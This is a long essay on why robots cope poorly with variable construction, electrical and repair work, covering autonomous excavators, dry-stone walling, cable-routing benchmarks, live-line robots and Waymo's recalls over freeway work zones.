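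Bedrock Robotics, an American company, fits existing excavators with sensors and software. During supervised testing, the machines loaded human-driven dump trucks on a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix, moving more than 65,000 cubic yards, according to Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test*. In August 2026, after a year of such testing, the company announced that its excavators were working on several American sites with nobody in the cab, Construction Dive reports. It claims that they are approaching human productivity. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* points out that the volumes in the announcement, such as 1.2 million cubic yards, are the sizes of the projects, and that the early deployments don't settle how reliable the machines are.

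These are some of the most repetitive jobs in construction. Moving 65,000 cubic yards on one site, at three cubic yards a scoop, takes more than 20,000 scoops, so mapping the site adds very little to the cost of each one. Digging a trench for one house's drain, past a gas pipe that isn't on any drawing, would be a different test. Investors still expect the market to grow. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has backed Gravis Robotics, which also automates excavators, in a $200 million deal.

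### A wall of irregular stones

Gravis came out of ETH Zurich, where researchers had an excavator build walls from stones that were all different. The machine measured each stone and calculated where to put it, with no learned policy for placing them, even though no two steps were the same.

Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous dry stone*, describe the method. The excavator picks up a stone and turns it in front of laser scanners to obtain a complete 3D model. It also scans the ground and the wall as it stands. The program looks along the wall's upper edge for places where a stone could go and compares the local shape there with the edges of the stones in stock. This cuts more than a million possible pairings to a few thousand. Rules from masonry handbooks then discard stones that would sit badly. One rule requires

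d/h > 0.5,

where d is the horizontal distance from the wall's face to the stone's centre of mass and h is the vertical distance, so that no stone stands on edge like a thin veneer. A physics engine checks whether the remaining candidates would stay put, and the program picks the one that leaves the smallest gaps. Planning takes about a minute per stone.

After each placement the excavator scans the wall again, because a stone may settle by a few centimetres and spoil any plan made in advance. The first wall used 40 stones with an average weight of about 760 kilograms. When the chosen position required turning a stone over, the machine raised an alert and a person had to flip the stone. On a second wall, of 109 stones, the excavator did the flipping itself. *HEAP* (2021) gives the average error in position as 13 centimetres, and the time as about 700 seconds a stone, or 1,300 with a flip.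 The method tolerates an error that would ruin almost any fitted joint, because each new plan starts from where the last stone ended up.

Machine learning came later and had a narrower purpose. In *A framework for robotic excavation and dry stone construction using on-site materials*, Johns, Wermelinger and colleagues (2023) trained a program to recognise individual stones on the ground, but still used geometric planning to choose where to place them. With this system, the excavator built a 65.5-metre retaining wall from boulders and reclaimed concrete on an active site.

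Equipment World's *Autonomous Excavator Builds Stone Retaining Wall (Video)* reports that the machine took 21 minutes to place each of the wall's 938 pieces, or 12.2 without the scanning, against about 11 minutes for a skilled operator. The scanning is set-up work that the machine has to repeat for every stone. At these rates, the whole wall takes about 330 hours with the autonomous excavator and 170 with an operator. But an operator usually has one or two helpers outside the cab, who guide the work and pack small stones into the gaps, so the human crew would spend some 340 to 520 hours of labour. The autonomous excavator also had a person in the cab, for safety and to help with driving. It therefore needed no more labour than a human crew, though it occupied an expensive machine for about twice as long.

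Measurement can thus replace learned generalisation when everything that matters is rigid and visible. Turning a stone in the gripper exposes its whole surface. Grütter and colleagues contrast this with their own boulder-digging machine, which had to react quickly to uncertain soil and rock shapes because precise geometry was not available. A wall with old cables hidden in it is closer to the digging problem.

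### What happens when the plan fails

Like the excavator that called for help with a stone, most construction robots call for help when something unexpected happens. Atibila and colleagues reviewed 214 articles published between 2010 and 2025 and sorted them by how much the robot contributes in such moments. They define six levels above purely manual work.

| Level | What the robot can do about the unexpected |
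|---|---|
| 1. Human-controlled execution | Stop and wait |
| 2. Adaptive manipulation | Adjust position or force within preset limits |
| 3. Learning from demonstration | Interpolate between examples that people have shown it |
| 4. Working with a digital building model | Notice that the building differs from the model and propose a correction |
| 5. Shared online knowledge | Look up how others solved a similar problem |
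| 6. Joint improvisation | Work out a new solution together with a person |

At level 1, concrete printers cannot adjust when the mix flows differently, and assembly robots halt when a part is outside its tolerance. A level 3 robot can tie bars of several diameters if it has learned from a few of them. Level 6 is an aspiration. Atibila and colleagues rate the robot's improvisation as 0% at level 1, 15%, 25% and 45% at levels 2, 3 and 4, and 85% at level 6, but they assigned these percentages rather than measuring them.

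The review also draws on earlier studies of construction crews, in which every recorded disruption required some adaptation. Typically, a foreman improvised a new plan and the crew carried it out. A robot at level 1 or 2 leaves all of this to the people around it. That is a minor burden when a bar-tying machine skips a blocked crossing and a worker ties it by hand, but in a repair, working out what to do may be most of the job.

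The review covers academic research, and its search terms favoured papers on collaboration between people and robots, so it may miss commercial machines. The work it found clusters at the lower levels, but this does not prove that the higher ones are out of reach. A current example is the humanoid that Shimizu is testing at a Tokyo tower. Quirke (2026), in *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*, reports that it inspects the site with cameras while walking a route that people set beforehand. Shimizu claims that such robots will handle several tasks and learn to paint from human workers.

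### Places where the work already repeats

If variation is the main obstacle, robots should do better wherever a site is already regular. Mines fit this prediction best. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless haul trucks in Western Australia since 2008. They follow mapped roads for years, and the company controls who and what may enter. Rio Tinto reported that in 2016 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit.

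SafeAI's machines allow a rough comparison between a mine and a building site. The company's customers are mostly large mining, paving and water projects. When the students costed its loader for a residential tower in Lima, it came out 13% more expensive than a driver. The job was small, with only 700 cubic metres of soil to move over 172 metres. Wages in Lima were also lower than on the company's usual projects, and the loader ran at the lower of its two speeds for safety. The site's irregularity was therefore at most one of several reasons for the higher cost.

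Lift shafts are also regular, since the same bolts go into the same walls on every floor. The Swiss lift maker Schindler has a robot that hauls itself up the shaft, drills the holes and sets the anchor bolts. Fitters still install the rails, doors and car. It helps that Schindler both makes the robot and installs the lifts, so it keeps the saving from the machine it pays for.

On a solar farm, the ground still slopes and turns to mud, but a robot can install the same kind of panel on the same kind of frame thousands of times. AES, an American power company, uses a robot called Maximo to lift the panels into place, and claimed in 2024 that it could halve both the time and the cost of installation.

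Data centres fit the prediction less well. They are large and marketed on their standard design, but TyBot did worse on one than on a bridge, because its task depends on the steel in the slab. For a robot to work well, the part of the site it touches has to repeat.

Shimizu returned to high-rises in the 2010s because their repeated floors ought to suit robots too, but it expected its new robots to take over only about 1% of the labour on a typical tower, according to MIT Technology Review's *Robots are going to redefine Japan's skylines*. People still worked on those floors by day, and rules at the time allowed autonomous vehicles on sites only at night and at weekends.

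All these places differ from an ordinary site in more than regularity. Mines and solar farms are big, have a single owner and offer years of similar work. The cases support the idea that repetition makes robots profitable, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from robots meeting fewer new situations and how much from scale. The two TyBot projects are a better test because they used the same machine and both jobs were large, though the students estimated part of the data-centre result.

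### Factories that make buildings

Moving the work indoors removes nearly all the variation, yet companies that build houses in factories have not taken over the market, which suggests that variation is not the only obstacle. Potter observes that countries with very different levels of prefabrication have broadly similar building costs.

Katerra was the most expensive attempt to move building work into factories. The Californian company, founded in 2015, raised about $2 billion, most of it from SoftBank, to make walls, floors and fittings in highly automated factories and put up the buildings itself. Projects ran late and over budget, its lender Greensill Capital collapsed, and in June 2021 it filed for bankruptcy. In Britain, the insurer Legal & General stopped production at its modular housing factory near Leeds in 2023, saying planning delays had kept it from getting enough orders. Another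 maker of factory-built homes, Ilke Homes, went into administration a few weeks later.

The companies behind these factories failed because a factory's costs continue every month while orders for housing rise and fall with interest rates and planning decisions, not because the machines had trouble with unfamiliar rooms. In the earlier formula for cost per job, F/n + v, a factory has a very large F and needs a large n, which depends on planners, lenders and buyers. The skyscraper factories had the same weakness on a smaller scale. A firm with uncertain orders does better to hire workers by the week, which is one reason the trades still do so much by hand. This would still be a reason if robots generalised perfectly, but a weaker one, because a robot that needed no special building or factory could move to whichever site had work.

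All3, a London company, is trying to combine the two approaches. In December 2026 it presented Mantis, a four-legged robot that carries up to 100 kilograms, reaches four metres and can swap tools to lift, install, inspect and finish. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *All3 unveils Mantis, a four-legged building-site robot* (2026) reports that All3's software designs each building for assembly by robots and that a factory cuts the timber parts to match. The first named site is a housing development in Koblenz, Germany, in 2027. All3 claims savings of up to 50% in time and 30% in cost, but it has not explained how it will measure them, and the robot has not yet worked on a commercial site.

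## Electrical work and repair

Builders can make a new tower more regular before robots start work on it, but an electrician has to take an old house as it is. An ordinary job is adding a circuit for a few sockets in an English house from the 1930s. The electrician surveys the house, switches off the supply, proves that the wires are dead, finds a route, pulls the cable through, connects it, and then tests and certifies the work. Much more is hidden from the electrician in some of these steps than in others, and some steps have to be done right the first time.

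| Step | What may stay unknown until work starts | Can the electrician undo a mistake? | What the electrician has to feel or infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | What is inside the walls | Yes, by making a new plan | Where old cables probably run |
| Isolate | Which breaker feeds which wires, since labels may be wrong | Yes, unless somebody touches a live wire first | Whether two circuits share a wire |
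| Prove dead | Whether a second supply enters the same box | Not after a shock | Whether the probe is touching metal or old paint |
| Find a route | Joists, pipes, brick infill | Plaster is easy to patch, a drilled water pipe is not | How the wall sounds and how the drill bites |
| Pull cable | Snags, sharp edges, tight bends | Usually, but torn insulation means new cable | How hard the cable resists |
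| Terminate | Depth of the box, state of the old wires | A few times, because each retry shortens the wire | Whether the screw has gripped the copper |
| Test | Faults in the existing wiring | Yes | Why a reading is wrong |
| Certify | Whether the hidden parts comply | A new certificate does not undo a fire | How far to trust work that nobody can see |

The contents of a wall can change a circuit's design as well as its route. Under British wiring rules, ordinary 2.5 mm² cable may carry 27 amperes when clipped to a surface but only 13.5 when surrounded by thermal insulation, which traps heat. An electrician who planned a 20-ampere circuit and finds the wall full of insulation needs thicker cable or another route.

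Length matters too. The voltage lost along a cable is

V = m · I · L / 1000,

where I is the current in amperes, L the length in metres, and m the loss in millivolts per ampere per metre. For 2.5 mm² cable m is 18, and the rules normally allow a socket circuit to lose 11.5 volts, so a 20-ampere circuit can be about 32 metres long. If a chimney adds a ten-metre detour to a 25-metre run, the job needs 4 mm² cable, which can go about 52 metres. A computer can do both calculations instantly, and a scanning robot can map the rooms. But somebody still has to find out what is in the wall, and that usually takes a drill.

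### Switching off the power

To isolate the circuit, the electrician turns off its breaker, fits a small padlock so that nobody can turn it back on, and keeps the key. To prove that the circuit is dead, the electrician checks the voltage tester on a source known to be live, measures between each pair of wires (live and neutral, live and earth, neutral and earth), and checks the tester again in case it failed in between. The steps and their order are explicit and the same in every house, so a robot could follow them.

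The danger comes from old wiring that breaks the assumptions behind the list. In some houses two circuits share a neutral wire. With one breaker off, the shared neutral reads zero volts while it is still connected at the fuse board, so the circuit tests as dead. If the electrician then disconnects the neutral, current from the other circuit's appliances has no return path, and the loose end rises to mains voltage. Experienced electricians know where this is common, such as in hall and landing lighting, and check the neutral for current before disconnecting it.

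A well-known precision result might apply to the padlock. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot that picked up a key from a table, turned it round between its grippers without putting it down, and opened a lock. Across the "Robot Olympics" tasks, which included this one, the company's robots averaged 52% success and 72% progress. If every success counts as full progress, the failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average. A comparison model without prior training on large-scale robot data never succeeded and averaged 9% progress.

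Scientific American reports that the robots completed 11 of the 15 challenges within months. But Rivière and Denain found no demonstration with a different lock. They suspect that the training covered only the locks shown, because the robot turned the key the right way up without looking at the keyhole. An electrician brings the same padlock to every job, so this hardly matters for isolation. Fuse boards, however, differ from house to house, and their labels may be wrong.

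### Getting the cable through

An electrician finds a route for a cable by tapping the wall, lifting a floorboard, drilling a small hole for a rod or a camera, and guessing the rest from how builders worked when the wall was put up. The movements that will get the cable through depend on the shape of the cavity.

*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2026) tested robots on 90 simulated puzzles of this kind, in which only a few movements succeed. Some involve threading a rope through holes, others guiding a part through a gap barely wider than itself. The best performer was a coding agent, a language model (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) that writes and runs its own control programs. It did much better when it could read the exact state of the simulation and start again as often as time allowed than when it had cameras, joint sensors and a single attempt.

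| Type of puzzle | Own sensors, one attempt | Full knowledge and retries |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a part through a narrow gap | 56% | 85% |
| Threading | 30% | 88% |
| Untangling | 51% | 62% |
| Fitting parts together | 10% | 85% |
| All 90 tasks | 43% | 86% |

Missing geometry explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues took 15 puzzles that the agent had solved with full knowledge and failed without it, and gave it back one kind of information at a time. The exact positions of the objects raised success by 4 percentage points and their exact shapes by 13, but both together raised it by 36, from 24% to 60%. An electrician in front of a closed wall doesn't know the exact position or shape of what is behind it. An agent like this one might therefore plan a cable run well with a good scan of the cavity but badly without one.

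The simulation was also easier than a real house because it helped the robot hold rigid parts. Even so, none of the seven agents spliced a wire using only the robot's sensors in the six hours they had. Four vision-language-action models, including π0.5, solved none of the 18 puzzles that suited their robot. They touched the right object in roughly a third to three-fifths of attempts but could not find the movement that would work. Nobody had trained them on these puzzles, and a robot would likewise have no training on an unfamiliar wall.

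Results with real cable are better when the robot knows the layout. *SILO* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained an arm in simulation to press cable into U-shaped clips on a table. The simulator treated the cable as a chain of short rigid links with springy joints, which is crude but fast. Scripted movements picked up the cable and carried it to each clip, and the learned policy took over only for the last stretch, where the cable bends unpredictably. When the real arm was working, a simulated copy made each movement first, and the real arm then moved to the position the copy had reached. This kept the real arm from hitting the clips.

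The real arm routed a rope through one clip in all 24 attempts, through two clips in 22 and through three in 18. An earlier system trained on thousands of demonstrations succeeded in 19, 14 and 12 attempts, and took about twice as long. The newer policy did as well with an Ethernet cable and a charger cable as with the rope, but it got a thicker HDMI cable through three clips in only 14 attempts. Variety in training helped here too. A policy trained with the cable's starting position varied by up to 40 centimetres succeeded from 15 of 20 test positions, compared with 5 for a policy trained without deliberate variation.

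Tao and colleagues gave their robot the shape and position of every clip, and acknowledge that this information may not be available in less structured places. Inside a wall, the cable is hidden and there may be no clips.

Practice on the real robot can replace simulation when the task setup is fixed. In *SymmGrid* (2026), an arm learned to insert a rope into a bracket on a table and reached 99.2% success in 18.5 minutes. A small weight held the rope taut. To compare such systems, *ManipulationNet* (2026) supplies plans for a 3D-printed board with four kinds of fixture, and a server sends each team the layout only during the test.

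Another approach is to change the fixings. *Long-Reach Robotic Manipulation for Assembly and Outfitting of Lunar Structures* (2026) uses open spiral hooks, so that a robot can lay a cable around them without threading an end through. The robot repeated one recorded movement at four hooks without a failure, while a person steered it from hook to hook. An electrician can similarly replace a hidden cable route with visible plastic trunking along the skirting board, which a robot might manage much sooner. Customers may refuse trunking in a living room, even if they accept it in a garage.

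### Making the connections

An old fuse board can hold dozens of wires that earlier electricians left in a tangle. In *Autonomously Unweaving Multiple Cables Using Visual Feedback* (2025), a robot always separated two cables that crossed twice, but it succeeded in only 65% of trials with three cables and five crossings. Most failures occurred because a cable didn't move as the program predicted. The robot did better with shoelaces than with electric cable.

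The strongest result for plugging in flexible cable comes from the Chinese battery maker CATL, whose humanoid robots connect high-voltage test plugs to finished battery packs. Pandaily's *Embodied AI Humanoid Robots Deployed at CATL Battery Production Line at Scale* reports that the robots succeed more than 99% of the time, work as fast as an experienced worker, and do three times as much in a day. If they are no faster at each connection, the extra output must come mainly from longer hours. According to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL*, the robots adjust their force as they push, cope with packs that arrive slightly out of position, and report connections that look wrong. The performance figures are CATL's own, and Monika's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* traces the announcement to a company press release.

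CATL's robot handles real variation, but it works at a station where similar packs keep arriving and the plugs are easy to reach. Rivière and Denain set a harder test, connecting three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and it is hard to see. They found in February 2026 that no robot had attempted it. In the best laboratory result they cite, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector into easily reached ports, succeeding every time and taking 27 seconds each.

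A 2026 contest also used only accessible ports. Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, asked teams to train a program in simulation to plug in fibre-optic cables, and let the ten best teams run theirs on a real robot. *Coding a Classical Robot Controller in the Age of Coding Agents*, by one of the teams, explains that the board's layout varied at random. The team spent six weeks having AI agents write a conventional controller, with mixed results. *Intrinsic AI Challenge*, a solo entrant's account, reports a score of 286 out of 300 when the program received exact positions, but a very different experience in the real-world evaluation. As in the simulated puzzles, much of the success depended on knowing exactly where things were.

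House wiring mostly ends in screw terminals, which are less forgiving than plugs. Somebody designed a plug to go in one way and stop when it is home. At a terminal, the electrician strips the insulation without nicking the copper, pushes the bare end in, and tightens the screw onto metal. The heat that a poor joint gives off is

P = I²R,

so at 20 amperes a joint with a resistance of a tenth of an ohm produces 40 watts, about as much as a soldering iron, inside a plastic box.

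A robot could have an advantage in tightening screws, because a powered screwdriver that measures its own torque should be more consistent than a hand. Torque alone does not prove that the screw is pressing on copper, though, because a screw can also tighten onto insulation.

An electrician can retry only a few times on an old wire, because each failed attempt shortens it. If the wire sticks out 60 millimetres and each failure uses up 15, three failures leave 15 millimetres, and the electrician has to join on a new piece. British socket boxes are also cramped, mostly 25 to 47 millimetres deep with several stiff wires in each. Physical Intelligence's robot could not attempt to turn a dress shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. A gripper like that would struggle in a socket box however well the robot's model generalised.

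### Testing what the plaster covers

The electrician's final tests catch some mistakes and miss others. One checks whether the breaker will cut the power quickly if a live wire touches earthed metal. The fault current is about

I = 218.5 / Z,

where 218.5 is 95% of the 230-volt supply and Z is the resistance, in ohms, of the whole loop through the live wire and back through the earth. A common type of 20-ampere breaker trips at once if at least 100 amperes flow. Suppose the supply contributes 0.35 ohms and a 30-metre cable 0.59. The fault current is then about 232 amperes, which is ample. If a bad earth joint adds 1.5 ohms, the current drops to about 90 amperes and the breaker may not trip in time.

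A test meter will reveal a joint that makes poor contact, but it may not reveal one that makes good contact today and works loose over years of warming and cooling. Meters can already run much of the test sequence at the press of a button, so a robot would have to do little at this step beyond attaching the leads. Interpreting a bad reading is harder, because the cause may be decades-old wiring elsewhere in the house.

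Certification is more about responsibility than skill. The person who signs vouches for the design, workmanship and tests, even for cable that is now hidden. A firm could sign for its robot's work, but its insurer would want to know how often the robot leaves a loose joint, and no published trial comes close to showing that for old houses.

### Robots on live power lines

Robots do electrical work most often where a mistake can kill the worker. In China, two-armed robots work on live 10,000-volt lines from an insulated bucket. China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026) describes one that strips the insulation from a live wire and installs a grounding ring. It reports that the job takes 25 minutes, compared with 60 by hand, and that 26 provincial and municipal power companies use such robots. An earlier China Daily article counted 10,000 jobs for one brand by the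 start of 2022. 科技日报's *智能机器人助力江西新干冬季保供* (2026) reports 177 jobs by the power company of Xingan county, in Jiangxi province.

The robots do some steps alone, but people stay in charge of the job.

- In Xingan, the robot finds the wire with its cameras, then grips, aligns, tightens and locks the fitting, while a crew controls the whole procedure remotely from the ground.
- In Zhenjiang, a robot located the wires, planned its own path and replaced a damaged insulator in 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025).
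- In Beijing, workers handed the robot a lead and it made the connection, in a job that took eight minutes, as 李 (2026), in *太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业*, reports.
- At about 3,000 metres in Gansu, a robot proved stable in the cold while following an operator's commands, CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) reports.

Engineers are also refining the remote control. *Teleoperated Live-Line Distribution Working Robot Based on Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes a robot that combines the operator's commands with its own and filters out sudden hand movements. This made the work faster in the laboratory, and the filter also worked during connections on real lines.

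The counts cover finished jobs and leave out how often an operator had to step in or a crew had to take over. They show that the machines are useful, but not how reliable they are on their own. They also come mostly from the utilities.

Poles differ in height, surroundings and weather, but the wires hang in the open, visible to a camera, and all of them take the same few fittings. Li, in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, quotes an industry source who credits the grid's controlled environment, and reports that State Grid, the main Chinese grid operator, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. Five hundred were to be humanoids for live-line work, at an average of five million yuan each. That price makes sense when the robot keeps a worker away from a deadly voltage and the power stays on for customers.

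There is much less reason to pay for a robot in a house, where an electrician can switch off one circuit for a few hours and remove most of the danger. A robot that still needs an operator would therefore save no wages and remove little risk, unless one specialist could serve several distant houses without travelling.

### Why a repair starts from a different object

Many live-line jobs add a standard part to a working line, but repair starts with something that no longer matches its drawings. After a terminal in a fuse board overheats, the plastic may have melted round the screw, the insulation may crumble when someone bends the wire, and the breaker may no longer slide off its rail. Earlier repairs change the equipment further, and often nobody recorded them.

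The number of possible conditions grows very fast with the number of parts. If each of 20 screws can be sound, rusted or missing, the cover they hold can be in 3²⁰ conditions, or about 3.5 billion. Most of these call for only a few responses, such as unscrewing, loosening with oil or drilling out, so a robot would need only to tell which response each screw requires, without having seen every condition.

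Damage can also make parts hard for a robot to identify. A vision model trained on thousands of intact sockets may not recognise a charred one. A manufacturer's 3D model helps show where a part should be, but it cannot show that the part has swollen and jammed.

### Taking phones, batteries and cars apart

Apple's recycling robots handle variety by working from a list of known iPhone models, each with its own routine. Liam, presented in 2016, dismantled a single model. Its successor Daisy handled nine in 2018 and 15 by 2019, at up to 200 phones an hour. Engineers add models to the list as phones age.

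Daisy can take apart damaged phones because it doesn't have to preserve them. It blasts the battery with air at about −80 °C to release the glue, and punches the screws out instead of unscrewing them, so a stripped screw head that would stop a repairer doesn't matter. But a phone it has taken apart will never work again, whereas a repair has to leave everything except the faulty part usable.

Batteries from electric cars are harder, because each manufacturer arranges, bolts and glues its packs differently, and the packs may hold a dangerous charge. *Robot Assisted Disassembly for the Recycling of Electric Vehicle Batteries* (Wegener et al., 2015) proposed that a robot undo the screws while a person beside it does the more complicated steps. In 2021, Oak Ridge National Laboratory demonstrated a system that could open used packs without anyone discharging them first. As with live lines, part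 of the benefit is keeping people away from the danger. Packs from crashed cars are the hardest, because the housing may be bent and the cells unstable, and a program made for the intact pack will send the robot to the wrong places for the bolts.

In vehicle repair, robots have made the most progress with tyres. In a few tyre shops, American start-ups have installed machines that find the wheel nuts by camera and remove the wheel. Across hundreds of car models, the wheel nuts are few, visible and arranged in a circle. A rusted nut or a wheel stuck to its hub would still need a mechanic. No similar machine is in ordinary use for repairing washing machines and boilers in people's homes, and owners often replace the appliance because an hour of skilled labour costs a good part of its price.

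### Diagnosis without hands

Finding a fault is partly reasoning, and software can help with that part without touching anything. If a break lies along a chain of 16 sockets, testing halfway shows which half contains it, and halving the remaining section each time finds the faulty section in four tests, since 2⁴ = 16.

When a fault such as a safety switch that keeps tripping has several possible causes, the quickest approach on average is to check them in order from highest to lowest p/t, where p is the probability of a cause and t is the time it takes to check.

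| Possible cause | Probability | Time to check | p/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty appliance | 60% | 5 minutes | 0.12 |
| Damp outdoor socket | 30% | 10 minutes | 0.03 |
| Damaged cable in a wall | 10% | 60 minutes | 0.002 |

Checking in this order takes 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 minutes on average, while the reverse order takes 72. A novice who opens the wall first wastes most of an hour on average and damages the plaster.

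A language model can supply such an order, explain an error code or find the right page of a manual, and technicians already use chatbots for this. The best measurement of the benefit comes from a similar job. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed about 5,000 customer-support agents who solved users' software problems by chat. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. The benefit to a tradesperson could be smaller, because support agents have the whole problem on a screen, while an electrician has to describe a smell or a warm switch to the model.

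Even after a perfect diagnosis, someone still has to do the physical work. In the example, the 15 minutes are spent unplugging appliances, opening a socket and tracing a cable, and the repair comes after that. Handling is also part of diagnosis, because the repairer learns some things, such as the resistance of a screw or the colour of a wire under its insulation, only by doing the job. A model that works through photographs and messages can make an apprentice more useful, and could one day direct a robot in the same way, but at present it needs a person to carry out the work.

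### What human electricians achieve

A robot on its first day in a strange house should arguably be compared with a first-year apprentice, who would not be working there alone, rather than with an electrician who never makes mistakes. In the United States, an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid training a year, or 8,000 to 10,000 hours in total. That is a small fraction of the 270,000 hours GEN-0 was trained on, but apprentices start with some 18 years of handling things, and a qualified electrician checks their work while they learn.

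Qualified electricians phone colleagues, suppliers and manufacturers' help lines, and some faults need a specialist. A robot therefore doesn't fall short of the human standard just because it calls a remote operator once in a job. It would be better to measure how long the call takes and whether the work is left in a safe state in the meantime.

Human technicians also have to make repeat visits. Industry surveys commonly find that about three-quarters to four-fifths of service visits solve the problem the first time, though many repeat visits are only for a missing part. If every visit succeeded with the same probability f, a job would take 1/f visits on average, or 1.25 at 80% and 1.9 at the 52% that Physical Intelligence's robots averaged. This understates the gap, because an electrician returns with the right part and a better idea of the fault, while a robot's second attempt often fails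 like its first.

Inspectors find faults in professional work as well. In much of the United States, an inspector checks new cables before the plasterboard goes on and again when the job is finished, and the electrician corrects whatever fails. Failure rates alone are a poor measure of quality, because local building departments keep their own records and a failure can be anything from a missing cover plate to a joint that could start a fire. The human baseline should still include inspection, since it catches errors the electrician missed and a robot's work would be inspected too.

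A fair trial would send electricians and robots to similar old houses, let both phone for help, count return visits, and open up a sample of finished joints. Joints with loose screws can pass every electrical test, so without opening some up, the trial could miss a difference in workmanship between the robots and the electricians.

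## Driverless cars at road works

A road crew that closes a freeway lane for the night creates a small one-off worksite in an otherwise regular place. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had repeated trouble with such sites in 2026. This is close to a natural experiment, because the cars and their software stay the same from one mile to the next and only the cones and signs are new. Cost explains little of the trouble. Waymo has already paid for the cars and sensors, and it provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The cars also had an easier task than a construction robot, since they only had to stay out of the worksite.

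### From the first entries to the freeway ban

Waymo reported to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway work zone on 11 April, and that five more such entries followed on 19 April (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

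On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. A passenger told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The planned remedy was a software update, and Waymo had no other owners or dealers to notify because it owns all the cars.

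The first version of Waymo's NHTSA report, dated 17 June, listed the remedy as still to come. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognised work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and made more remote help available. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis* dates the return of freeway service to late July, so the return may have been gradual.

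More cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the November recall documents, which list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. If both dates are right, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes three days after the update.

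California's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the events slightly differently. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department cited three cars that entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November. The department's statement does not mention 9 November. The three cars may be among Waymo's eight, or the two accounts may date the same incident differently. In the second case, those cars did not yet have the 6 November update, so it did not fail on them.

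The DMV also cited an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 and drove briefly onto the shoulder. On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Its spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the new incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, though Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that it will keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

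On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no fix, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the update for it on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

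### Failures of recognition and failures of priority

Waymo attributed the spring entries to cars failing to recognise the work zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. Waymo said one or both causes applied to the seven Bay Area cars, but did not say how many cars each cause affected.

A simplified model shows why the two causes need different fixes (Waymo has not published how its software weighs such choices). Let q be the probability that the software gives to a lane being closed, C the cost it assigns to driving in a closed lane, and H the cost it assigns to the alternative, such as braking hard or forcing a way into the next lane. A car that picks the cheaper option enters the lane when

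qC < H.

If C is 20 and H is 2, the car enters whenever it puts the chance of a closure, q, below 10%. Better recognition corrects the error of entering a closed lane, because it raises q when the lane is closed. If C is only 1.5, the car enters even when it is certain that the lane is closed, and more training images of cones would not stop it.

Engineers can raise C, but setting it too high causes other problems. At C = 200, the car would avoid any lane with more than a 1% chance of being closed. It might then brake hard in front of fast traffic because of a cone that had fallen off a lorry.

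The priority error is also a failure to generalise, although the car may see the scene correctly. On an ordinary freeway, keeping clear of merging traffic should nearly always take priority over a faint sign of a closure. The right action changes at a work zone, so this is a behavioural change in Gao and colleagues' sense.

Waymo's trouble with floods is a clearer example of a car detecting a hazard and then responding badly. On faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

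The recall over hand signals also suggests a weakness in memory. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, then briefly lost sight of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The boulder-digging excavator had a similar problem when its own bucket hid the rock.

### Why one fix missed the next closure

Road closures are more standardised than old houses. Under US national guidance, the line of cones that closes a freeway lane should have a length of

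L = W × S,

where L is in feet, W is the width of the lane in feet and S is the speed limit in miles per hour. A 12-foot lane at 65 miles per hour needs 780 feet, or about 240 metres. The cones may stand up to 65 feet (20 metres) apart along that line and twice as far apart beside the closed lane, so a car can easily pass between them. A human driver understands that the row of cones forms a barrier, but software that judges each cone as a separate obstacle might find a clear path.

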